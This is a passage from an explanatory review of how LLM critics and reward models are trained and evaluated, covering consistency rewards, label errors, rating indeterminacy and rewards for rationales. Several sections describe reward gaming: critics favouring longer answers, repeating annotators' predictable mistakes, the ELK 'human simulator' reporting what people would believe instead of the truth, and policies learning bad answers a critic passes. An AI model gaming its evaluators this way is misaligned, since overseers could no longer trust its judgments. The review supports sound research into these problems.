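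Some of the improvement does look like better judgment. None of the training focused on code, but ConsistRM still beat label training on CodePrefBench, a test of comparing computer programs. The smaller critic scored 66.6 with ConsistRM and 62.1 with label training, and the larger critic scored 72.1 with ConsistRM and 69.7 with label training.

### Combining stability with labels

If labels are available, a developer can reward stability without rewarding stable mistakes. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained critics at Meta with a reward for being right in both orders. The critic judges a pair twice, with the answers swapped, and a correct verdict in only one order isn't enough. Here is what different critics would earn on average under three rewards, if no ties are allowed:

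| Critic | Matches the majority of eight verdicts, fixed order | Matches the label, averaged over both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always prefers the first answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Ordinary agreement training rewards a critic that always picks the first answer as much as one that guesses. If the reward instead requires the right verdict in both orders, a critic that always picks the first answer gets nothing, and neither does one that is consistently wrong. But rewards also become rarer. A critic that is right 60% of the time in each order, independently, succeeds on only 36% of pairs, and if it fails every attempt at a pair, that pair provides no training signal for GRPO.

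Liang and colleagues collected figures that are consistent with an advantage for this approach. An 8-billion-parameter Llama critic from the J1 project scored 42.0 on JudgeBench. A Llama critic of the same size scored 30.2 after ordinary RL on labels and 33.4 with ConsistRM. But J1 used different training data, so the gap may not be due to the reward.

A developer could instead add a separate stability reward to an agreement reward, but then the weights matter. Suppose a critic gets an item right with probability p. It earns 1 for matching the label and λ for matching another of its own verdicts. On average, a right verdict earns 1 + λp and a wrong one earns λ(1 − p), so training favours the wrong verdict when:

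$$p < \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

If λ is 1 or less, a wrong verdict never earns more than a right one. If λ is 2, a wrong verdict earns more on any item the critic gets right less than 25% of the time, because the stability reward outweighs the reward for matching the label. At p = 0.2, for instance, a wrong verdict earns 1.6 and a right one 1.4. Too much weight on stability would therefore reinforce the critic's mistakes on the items it gets wrong most often.

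In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce conflicts between a critic's scores and its direct comparisons. They first fine-tuned the critic on example judgments, then trained it to prefer unbiased judgments to biased ones, and finally used GRPO with what they call a consistency reward. According to the main text, this reward favours groups of judgments that agree across formats and penalizes contradictions.

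The formula in the appendix works differently. It scores each output separately against reference scores or labels:

- A comparison with written reasoning earns 2 if the verdict fits the order of the two reference scores, and 0 otherwise.
- A score for a single answer earns 2 minus its distance from the reference score, with a minimum of 0.
- A short verdict without reasoning earns 2 if it exactly matches the reference label, and 0 otherwise.

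This is an agreement reward applied to several formats, because it never compares the critic's outputs with each other. Consistency should still improve, since a critic that matches the references in every format can't contradict itself. But the partial credit for scores still allows some contradictions. If the reference scores are 7 and 6 and the critic gives 6 and 7, it gets half the maximum reward for each score, even though the order is reversed.

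The last stage of FairJudge's training raised agreement with human labels from 74.5% to 76.8% on PandaLM, and by 2.0 and 2.7 points on two other tests. The full training also raised consistency between the critic's scores and its comparisons from 60.59% to 65.52%, but that gain is measured against the untrained model, so the last stage may account for only part of it. FairJudge is therefore good evidence for training on labels in several formats, but not for rewarding stability itself.

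### When stability and accuracy move in opposite directions

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a case where training made a model more stable but less accurate. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then judged its own arguments by comparing all 28 pairs in both orders.

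The reward was for argument quality. If the judge reversed its preference when the order of the arguments changed, the comparison counted as a tie. This kept such reversals from deciding which arguments won, but it didn't reward the judge for keeping its preference stable.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on new moral questions. When they reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, its choice flipped in 6.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% before training. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also accepted the user's framing of a personal problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. They suggest that the model had learned to reach a firm verdict, and that the easiest way to do so is to accept the premises in the prompt.

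After training, the model was more stable when answering moral questions but less stable when comparing arguments. Of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it left 47.3% without a winner, up from 33.5% before training. In most of these, its preference changed with the order of the arguments (38.5% of all pairs, up from 29.9%), and it called the rest ties. On the pairs it resolved both before and after training, it agreed with human preferences about equally often (82.4% before, 82.2% after). A stability test in one role is therefore weak evidence of stability in the other.

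The study shows that order flips can halve while accuracy falls, so fewer flips don't prove better judgment. Each version of the training ran only once, but the pattern also appeared in two variants, one with artificial dilemmas and one that trained the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. The training didn't reward stability, so the study doesn't show that stability rewards reduce accuracy.

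The tests of the original judge also suggest why removing flips may add little accuracy. Flips were most common on pairs that people rated as nearly equal, where 35.1% of verdicts changed with the order. Even when the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on these pairs, it matched the human preference only 55.0% of the time. Training a critic to be stable on such pairs would mostly hide its uncertainty, because its consistent verdicts would still be little better than guesses.

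If the trouble with a critic's own votes is that they repeat its own errors, votes from other models might work better. Liu tested this on policies rather than critics, using fine-tuning on selected answers rather than RL. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems. Liu kept solutions whose answers matched a target, fine-tuned the model on them, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. The target was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer. Liu then repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model:

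| Target | Gain on MATH-500, 1.5 billion parameters | Gain on MATH-500, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Consensus of other models | 4.5 points | 8.5 points |
| True answers | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |

Training on the consensus of others improved the smaller model three times as much as training on its own majority. For the larger model, the difference disappeared. Liu's explanation is that a stronger model's own samples are reliable enough to learn from. But the larger model started with a lower MATH-500 score (50.5% versus about 55%), so the accuracy of single answers can't fully explain the result. The sharpening example suggests that the accuracy of the majority may matter more, since a model with noisy answers can still have a reliable majority. Liu ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

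Other models share some of the same errors, though. In Liu's tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model and 0.47 between models from different developers, which is still far from independent. The overlap may be worse for critics, since Rao and Callison-Burch often found different critics giving the same wrong verdict. A new critic trained on the consensus of several critics would then learn the mistakes they share.

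## When does agreement with gold labels differ from accuracy?

Critics can share mistakes with human labelers as well as with each other. If some gold labels are wrong, a critic's agreement rises when it repeats those mistakes and falls when it avoids them. Two critics with the same agreement can therefore differ in accuracy.

### Independent and shared errors

Take items with two possible verdicts, one of them right, such as whether a proof is valid. Let e be the share of gold labels that are wrong and a the critic's accuracy. If the critic's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels, the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

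$$\text{agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

When the label error rate e is 0.2, a perfect critic agrees with only 80% of the labels. Agreement still rises with accuracy as long as e is below one half, so it ranks critics correctly. But the differences between critics shrink. At e = 0.2, a ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a six-point difference in agreement.

Shared mistakes change this. If f is the critic's error rate (1 − a) and s is the share of items on which the critic and the label are both wrong, then:

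$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e - f + 2s$$

Here are five critics, all compared with labels that are wrong 20% of the time:

| Critic | Accuracy | Critic and label both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Independent mistakes | 95% | 1% | 77% |
| Independent mistakes | 85% | 3% | 71% |
| Makes only mistakes that are also in the labels | 85% | 15% | 95% |
| Reproduces every label | 80% | 20% | 100% |

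The least accurate critic has the highest agreement with the gold labels, and the perfect critic ranks third. In general, a less accurate critic has higher agreement than a more accurate one if more than half of its extra mistakes also appear in the labels.

Agreement can sometimes show that a critic shares the gold labels' errors. If the critic's errors are independent of the labels' errors, agreement can't exceed 1 − e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. So if 20% of labels are wrong and a critic agrees with 90% of all labels, it must be repeating some of the mistakes. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Developers rarely know e, but they can estimate it by having experts relabel a sample more carefully.

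The labels' error rate also varies between items. If an item's label is no more accurate than a random guess, agreement on that item doesn't measure the critic's accuracy. If annotators usually mislabel a certain kind of item, a critic lowers its agreement with the labels by judging those items correctly.

### Random mistakes and predictable ones

An agreement reward has the same effect during training. A right verdict matches the label with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e, so training favours the right verdict on any kind of item that annotators get right more than half the time.

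If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the critic can't learn to repeat the mistakes, because nothing about an item predicts whether its label is wrong. A correct rating gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.2, so with enough data the critic can become more accurate than its labels.

Now suppose that the annotators like long answers. In 75% of pairs the better answer is also the longer one, and they always choose it. In the other 25% the worse answer is longer, and they choose it 80% of the time. Again, 20% of the labels are wrong. But a critic that always chose the longer answer would agree with 95% of the labels, while a perfect critic would agree with 80%. The first critic would be right on only 75% of pairs, which makes it less accurate than the annotators, and collecting more labels from them wouldn't help.

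Real annotators are less extreme. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always preferring the longer answer reproduces about 57% of human labels on Chatbot Arena. Some of those longer answers were surely better, so the 57% isn't an error rate. But a small bias can have a large effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which studies how raters' condition during work affects their choices, gives an example in which the chance of preferring one answer shifts from 50% to 53%. If the shift recurs across a class of prompts, one style of answer gets a consistent advantage. With an exact-match reward, a critic that could recognise the style would learn to choose it every time.

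Critics can also end up with stronger biases than people have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested LLM critics and reward models (models that score answers, usually without written reasoning) on features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. These models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and across the features they went against the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Correcting a bias can also go too far. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best current ones penalise them.

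Random labeling mistakes also do some harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two small reward models on human preferences after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved one model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, and swapping 33% halved the other's. As more labels were swapped, the correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Labels contain no information about quality when half of them are swapped, but the resulting scores still tended to rise with length.

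*Theia* (2026) found both kinds of mistake in a large set of labelled images of accidents and disasters. Annotators gave opposite labels to nearly identical pictures of small, contained fires, which looks like random error. They also overlooked things, such as a bicycle accident, and an automated judge then penalised models for describing them accurately. These omissions all make accurate descriptions look wrong, so a critic trained on such labels could learn to reject claims about whatever people tend to overlook.

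### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an extreme case of this problem, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Developers add a part called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on answers from people who watch the video.

The reporter could learn to answer in two ways. A "direct translator" puts what the AI has inferred about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

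If people make predictable mistakes in the training data, the human simulator reproduces them and gets the higher reward. If people make no such mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers during training, so the data can't determine which one the AI learns. Christiano and colleagues worry that the human simulator may be simpler to learn. A translation has to cover the AI's model of the world, which could become enormous, while human reasoning stays the same size.

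A critic is in much the same position as the reporter. When it reads our odd-numbers proof, it could check whether the argument covers every case, or it could predict whether the annotator would pass it. The two methods give different verdicts when an annotator in a hurry misses the repeated k.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. One of their examples is close to a critic: a model that learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct, and then meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. They prove two main results about training on an evaluator's feedback:

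- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that is fully optimised for the reward simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator.

The first result follows closely from the arithmetic above, because a model earns more reward by reproducing a predictable mistake than by avoiding it. It assumes a model that does as well as possible under every change of circumstances, which no real critic does. The second result shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not how likely training is to produce a simulator. It also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the models that earn the same reward. Real training methods are more likely to produce some of these models than others, and the main disagreement is over which kind.

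### Replies to the argument

Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about dealing with mistakes in the data. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative, so that the model isn't penalised for answering honestly when the person is unsure. A second model could point out how the person might be wrong before they choose a label. Developers could also find the few examples that most strongly push the model towards simulation, then relabel or discard them.

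Even perfect labels would not determine which of the two reporters training produces. *ELK prize results* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) describes a contest for ways to make training favour the direct translator. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it had a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

One family of proposals used the idea that small changes in the world should cause small changes in the answers. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a fake picture of the diamond in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once he is fast enough to put it up between two frames, the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays the same. Training could therefore penalise jumps. The counterexample is an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes what it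 stores but greatly changes what the sentence means, so an honest reporter's answers would also jump.

These counterexamples are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the contest used a worst-case standard. A proposal failed if it broke down for any AI that could plausibly exist, however unlikely. Some of the proposals might work well on the critics people actually train.

Another reply is to avoid human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did this for several tasks, including guessing an author's gender from a writing sample, which language models do much better than people. On that task, training without labels clearly beat training on human ones. On average, a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained without human labels also matched one trained with them, although it did worse on mathematics and code. These results are evidence that models contain knowledge that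 human labels fail to bring out.

But without labels, a method needs another way to identify the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets in which some other feature stood out more than truth, and this affected all the methods it studied. It concludes that earlier results may have been too optimistic because they came from idealised datasets. Stability rewards have a similar problem, since a critic can consistently follow the wrong rule.

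*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model to predict what evaluators of different quality would say, then asking it in use to predict what an ideal evaluator would say. This uses flawed labels without treating them as the truth, but it depends on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator it has never seen.

### When several ratings are acceptable

So far each item has had one right verdict. With toxicity or helpfulness, a single rater may find two verdicts reasonable under different readings of the instructions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing raters to choose one hides the fact that they found both reasonable.

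Suppose 30% of people think a comment can only be called toxic, 30% think it can only be called not toxic, and 40% would accept either. If they have to choose, the last group picks "not toxic". Here are two critics, each run many times on the comment:

| | Only "toxic" | Either | Only "not toxic" | Chooses "toxic" when forced | Would accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
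| Critic 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Critic 2 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

Critic 1 has the same views as the human raters but picks "toxic" when it would accept either label. Its forced choices therefore seem to disagree with theirs, while critic 2's match exactly. A moderator who wants to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic would get the right answer from critic 1 and the wrong one from critic 2. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which labels raters would have accepted unless the instructions tell them what to do when more than one seems right.

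They tested eight models from 2024 and earlier on 11 rating tasks. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices. A second measure was how well a model's decisions to allow or suppress comments matched people's when every acceptable answer counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse on this measure than Mistral Small, which did best on it but ranked seventh of eight on forced choices.

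However, the human raters had made only forced choices and hadn't been asked to mark every acceptable answer. Guerdan and colleagues simulated the missing answers by assuming that some of the people who chose one verdict would also have accepted the other. They varied this share over the range they measured in the models, which could answer both kinds of question. The size of the effect therefore depends on whether people resemble models in this respect. Still, the study shows that the choice of critic can depend on whether raters would also accept another answer, which ordinary labels don't record.

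Developers can address this problem by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it, or by asking raters to mark every acceptable answer. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting them for the whole dataset.

### Rewarding a whole distribution

People also disagree, as they did when comparing answers in the SAGE study. An ordinary agreement reward trains the critic to give a single rating and discards the disagreement. The critic could instead predict what share of people would give each rating.

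The reward then needs to be highest when the predicted shares are correct. One that works is the Brier score, a penalty from weather forecasting. If the critic gives rating k a probability of q_k and a randomly chosen person gives rating y, the penalty is:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_k (q_k - \mathbb{1}[y = k])^2$$

The last term is 1 for the rating the person gave and 0 for the others. In the earlier example, five people rated an answer 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Three possible predictions would do as follows, where the exact-match column assumes that the critic draws one rating from its own prediction:

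| Prediction | Chance of an exact match | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly a 5 | **40%** | 1.20 |
| 20% for each score from 1 to 5 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 20% each for 1, 3 and 4, and 40% for 5 | 28% | **0.72** |

Unlike exact match, the Brier penalty favours predicting the true shares. It works even when each training item has only one person's label, as long as the critic sees enough similar items. But it doesn't account for the order of the ratings, so it penalises probability wrongly placed on a 4 as much as probability wrongly placed on a 1. Comparing the shares at or below each level fixes this.

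If several people have rated each item, a developer can compare the two distributions directly. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where p_k is the share of people who gave rating k:

$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

This measure heavily penalises a critic for giving almost no probability to a rating that some people chose. Guerdan and colleagues found that, among measures that need only forced choices, this one often picked the best critics.

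Some evidence suggests that models can identify where people will disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models and three human annotators the same questions about court opinions. The less the annotators agreed on a question, the more often the models answered that it was unknown or hard to say. In the CulturalRiddles study, Nguyen and colleagues found that when two critics disagreed on an answer, native speakers also disagreed on it 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the critics agreed. However, recognising a contentious item is easier than predicting exactly how people will split on it.

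Predicting the split also doesn't remove a shared bias. If 80% of people prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident, the best prediction is 80%, which at least shows that 20% disagreed.

### When human judgment is the standard

Agreement with gold labels can differ from accuracy only if there is a truth that doesn't depend on the raters. For taste, helpfulness or empathy, there may be no such truth. If most well-informed people find a message comforting after thinking about it, it's hard to see what it would mean for them to be wrong. On this view, quality means agreement with suitable people, and poor labels should be replaced with better ones.

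Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyAlign* that human judgment partly defines what counts as a privacy violation, because a violation depends on what people expect to happen to their information. They had 599 people compare messages and other actions that AI agents drafted for users, and mark whether each one leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed.

The researchers checked the crowd's labels by carefully labelling 60 of the responses themselves. The crowd's majority verdict agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.62 for leaks but only 0.39 for omissions. Part of the reason is that annotators saw the two responses but not the full records the agent had worked from, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response included the missing detail. If both responses left it out, annotators had little chance of noticing. Better omission labels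 would therefore require showing annotators more of the records. For leaks, some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in norms, and it isn't obvious that the researchers' judgment should take precedence.

Tamber and colleagues then trained critics on the crowd's preferences and on the share of annotators who had flagged each leak. They left out the omission labels, which were too sparse to learn from. The best critic's accuracy at predicting the preferred response rose from 52% to 83%. An agent trained on its ratings leaked in 28% of its responses, down from 56%, but omitted something important in 62%, up from 53%. The critic matched the labels much better than before, but the labels covered only part of what makes a response good.

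The same labels worked better when an untrained critic read the annotators' comments on two earlier responses before comparing new ones. The resulting agent leaked about as rarely (29%) and omitted slightly less than before training (51%). The instructions told the critic to treat the comments as guidance, not as the truth, which let it overrule an annotator who had missed something.

Better labels also made a large difference in CulturalRiddles. Each riddle had one official answer, and counting only exact matches missed about 47% of the answers that were finally accepted as correct. When native speakers and critics judged the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 moved from fifth place to third. The critics agreed well with those native speakers overall, but they still rejected many valid answers that differed from the official one. These valid but different answers made up only about 6% of the responses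 that people or simple rules had scored, so a critic could reject a quarter of them and lower its overall agreement by less than two percentage points.

The case for relying on agreement is therefore strongest when the raters are suitable, have the relevant information and have taken enough time. It also requires the critic to match them on unusual items as well as common ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests that critics differ more from people on subjective criteria, where this case matters most. On those criteria, critics agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but agreement between critics and people was only 58% to 66% as high. Critics were much closer to people on the one criterion with a checkable answer.

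### Correcting for known errors

A developer who knows how often a critic is wrong can correct its overall results without improving the critic. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs the critic's sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails:

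$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a critic has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 66% of a model's answers, the formula gives the share of good answers as (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 60%. This matches the pass rate, because if 60 of 100 answers were good, the critic would pass 54 of them and 12 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 66.

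This critic overstates a model's pass rate when fewer than 75% of the model's answers are good and understates it when more than 75% are. Two models can therefore look closer in quality than they are.

To estimate the two rates, developers need a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples would give a confidence interval less than 10 points wide for a critic that, like this one, passes 30% of answers. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so it can fix a published score but not the training reward for a particular answer.

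The correction still works if the new answers contain a different share of good ones, as long as the critic's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Those rates may change if the policy has trained on the critic's ratings and learned to write bad answers that the critic passes. Suppose 60% of the answers are still good but specificity has fallen to 0.5. The critic now passes 74%, and the old correction gives an estimate of 73% good, a false gain of 13 points. If the error rates depend on something measurable, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group of answers separately and then averaging. Collecting new calibration labels for the new policy would be safer.

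The formula also relies on the calibration labels being correct. Suppose that only 50% of the answers are good, and the annotators pass all of these and a fifth of the bad ones. They pass 60% in total, so a correction based on their labels will give 60%, however many labels they provide. Correcting for the annotators' errors as well would lower the estimate to 50%, but estimating those errors requires more trustworthy labels. A test suite or proof checker can sometimes supply these for code or mathematics, but for helpfulness or empathy, developers eventually have to decide whose judgment to accept.

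## Can a critic reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons?

Most of the rewards described so far depend only on the critic's verdict, so a critic can earn them with a bad rationale. This happens more often when there are few verdicts to choose from. Suppose a critic finds the real reason on some pairs of answers and guesses on the rest. If it picks the better answer 80% of the time, it found the real reason on 60% of pairs and guessed right on another 20%, so a quarter of its rewarded judgments were lucky. With ten options instead of two, only about 3% would be lucky at the same accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this point in *EnGRICH* to explain why rewarding the final answer works well for mathematics problems but less well for comparisons.

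A critic can also beat random guessing without reading carefully, by always picking the longer answer. If the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs and careful checking gives the right verdict in 80%, checking raises the average reward per pair by only 0.05, so training will favour it only weakly.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often models reach the right result through flawed reasoning. On mathematics problems, the reasoning and the answer were almost always right or wrong together. When choosing between two answers, models often gave the right preference with a flawed critique. The rate was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1, a critic with 7 billion parameters. But a grading model compared each mathematics solution with a correct one and each critique with a human's, so a sound reason in a critique could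 count as a flaw if the human hadn't mentioned it.

### Stable verdicts with changing reasons

If a critic bases its verdict on a definite reason, we might expect it to repeat the reason as consistently as the verdict. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this at the software company Workday. Four models judged 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review stayed within its word limit. Each model judged every text 90 times at temperature 0 and gave a short justification each time.

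For each of the four sets of questions, verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. To compare the justifications, the software extracted the key part of each one, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped those that were nearly identical in meaning. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group:

| Question | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19.4% |
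| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35.2% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76.0% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83.3% |
| Does the review give at least two project examples? | 95.9% |
| Does the review contain a specific phrase about growth? | 99.2% |

The clearest failure is in checking the word limit. A critic might count 185 words in a review on one run and 192 on the next, and pass the review both times. At least one of those counts must be wrong, even if both verdicts are right. Shergadwala sensibly recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code.

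The low figure for "action-oriented" is less worrying, because changing reasons are a problem mainly when they can't all be true. If a critic cites the word "transform" on one run and "lead" on another, both may be good evidence. The grouping was also strict, so some apparent changes may be paraphrases.

A critic's reasons can be stable but false, since it could make the same counting mistake every time. Rewarding a critic for writing similar critiques, as ConsistRM does, could therefore make its reasons more repeatable without making them better.

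### Comparing a critic's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared critics' reasons with human ones. They work mainly on Alibaba's Qwen team, and call their measure "rationale consistency". It takes three steps:

1. GPT-5 turns the human annotators' comments on a pair of answers into a list of separate, specific complaints. It drops vague remarks and merges duplicates. The researchers kept 1,000 pairs with three to seven complaints each, from a dataset called HelpSteer3.
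2. The critic lists its five most important reasons and gives a verdict.
3. Another model scores how fully each of the critic's reasons matches each human one, from 0 to 1. The software then finds the best one-to-one pairing, so one broad reason can't match several human ones.

If S_k is the total score of the best pairing for pair k, and H_k is the number of human reasons, then over N pairs:

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

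In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human annotators preferred answer B and made four points: answer A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. But o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for mentioning the character limit in its heading, which matched none of the four points and scored 0%. The larger model, o3, checked the lengths, identified the missing name and matched three points, for a score of 75%.

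Across 19 models, those with more accurate verdicts generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. The verdicts of o3-mini were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdict accuracy, but its rationale consistency was much lower.

Even the best models scored only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement, but that is hard to judge without a human baseline, since a second group of annotators might also have listed different complaints. The measure also counts only how many of the human reasons the critic finds, so a critic that lists three good reasons and two invented ones scores the same as one that lists the same three and two harmless remarks.

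Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training because it is hiding a different goal. The study doesn't show any intent to deceive. It attributes the wrong reasons to training, which lets careful checking decline because checking takes effort and barely increases the reward.

### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

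The Qwen team then trained critics with GRPO in two ways. One group earned an exact-match reward for its verdicts. The other group's reward also depended on the critic's reasons:

$$r = r_{\text{verdict}} \times r_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad r_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k} m_k P_k$$

Here m_k is 1 if the critic's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of the first k reasons that match. This is average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for putting good results first.

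Suppose there are four human reasons and the critic lists five, three of which match. If the matches come first, the rationale reward is 0.75. If they come last, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. A critic therefore loses reward by listing unmatched reasons first. But reasons after the last match don't lower the reward, so the critic could add invented faults at the end of the list.

The two groups earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, but their reasons diverged. Here is the rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators:

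| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on verdicts alone made the critic's reasons less like people's. It relied more on vague claims, such as saying that the code had a logical error but not where it was. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. With the combined reward, this share fell to 0.05%. Part of that drop may be due to format, since the human lists in the training data contained specific complaints rather than praise.

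The combined reward also improved verdicts on two tests. RM-Bench tests whether a critic notices small errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code:

| Critic | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% | 82.9% |
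| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 84.6% |

The average gain over verdict-only training was about 5 points. This is good evidence that learning people's reasons can help a critic judge new items, perhaps because a list of specific complaints contains much more information than one preference.

Rewarding reasons alone didn't work. The critic began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, because nothing in the reward connected the two.

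*R-Align* (2026) found a similar pattern, using a model to judge whether each critic's rationale fit a reference rationale. On one set of human preferences, verdict-only training raised an 8-billion-parameter critic's accuracy by 1.5% but made its reasoning worse. When training also rewarded the rationale, a critic of that size gave the right verdict with an acceptable rationale on 70.3% of RewardBench 2, 4.2 points more than a verdict-only critic with 14 billion parameters. The smaller critic also gave right verdicts with bad rationales 4.2 points less often, which implies that the two were about equally accurate and that comparing only their verdicts would have missed the difference in reasoning.

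### Learning from a few human critiques

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets contain only verdicts. EnGRICH, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, aims to make better use of a small number of critiques. Its training set has 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques.

Two helper models learn from those critiques. One reads a task and two answers, then lists one to five key points that a good critique should mention. The other compares the critic's rationale with this list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the rationale's score is:

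$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A right verdict earns 1 + 0.5q, where q is the rationale's score. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a badly formatted judgment earns −1. A rationale that matches two key points, misses one and gets one wrong has a q of 4/7, or 0.57, so a right verdict earns 1.29. Leaving out the incorrect claim would have raised q to 0.67, so the critic earns more by omitting a point than by getting it wrong.

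This reward always scores a right verdict higher than a wrong one, whereas the Qwen team's reward can score them equally. It still separates judgments that a verdict-only reward would score equally. If all eight judgments of a pair are right, training makes the ones with better rationales more likely.

EnGRICH also handles pairs on which all eight judgments are wrong, from which the critic would normally learn nothing under GRPO. The software picks one of the wrong judgments and shows the critic which key points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the right verdict. If the critic's second attempt is right, it replaces the first, and training makes the critic more likely to produce that judgment.

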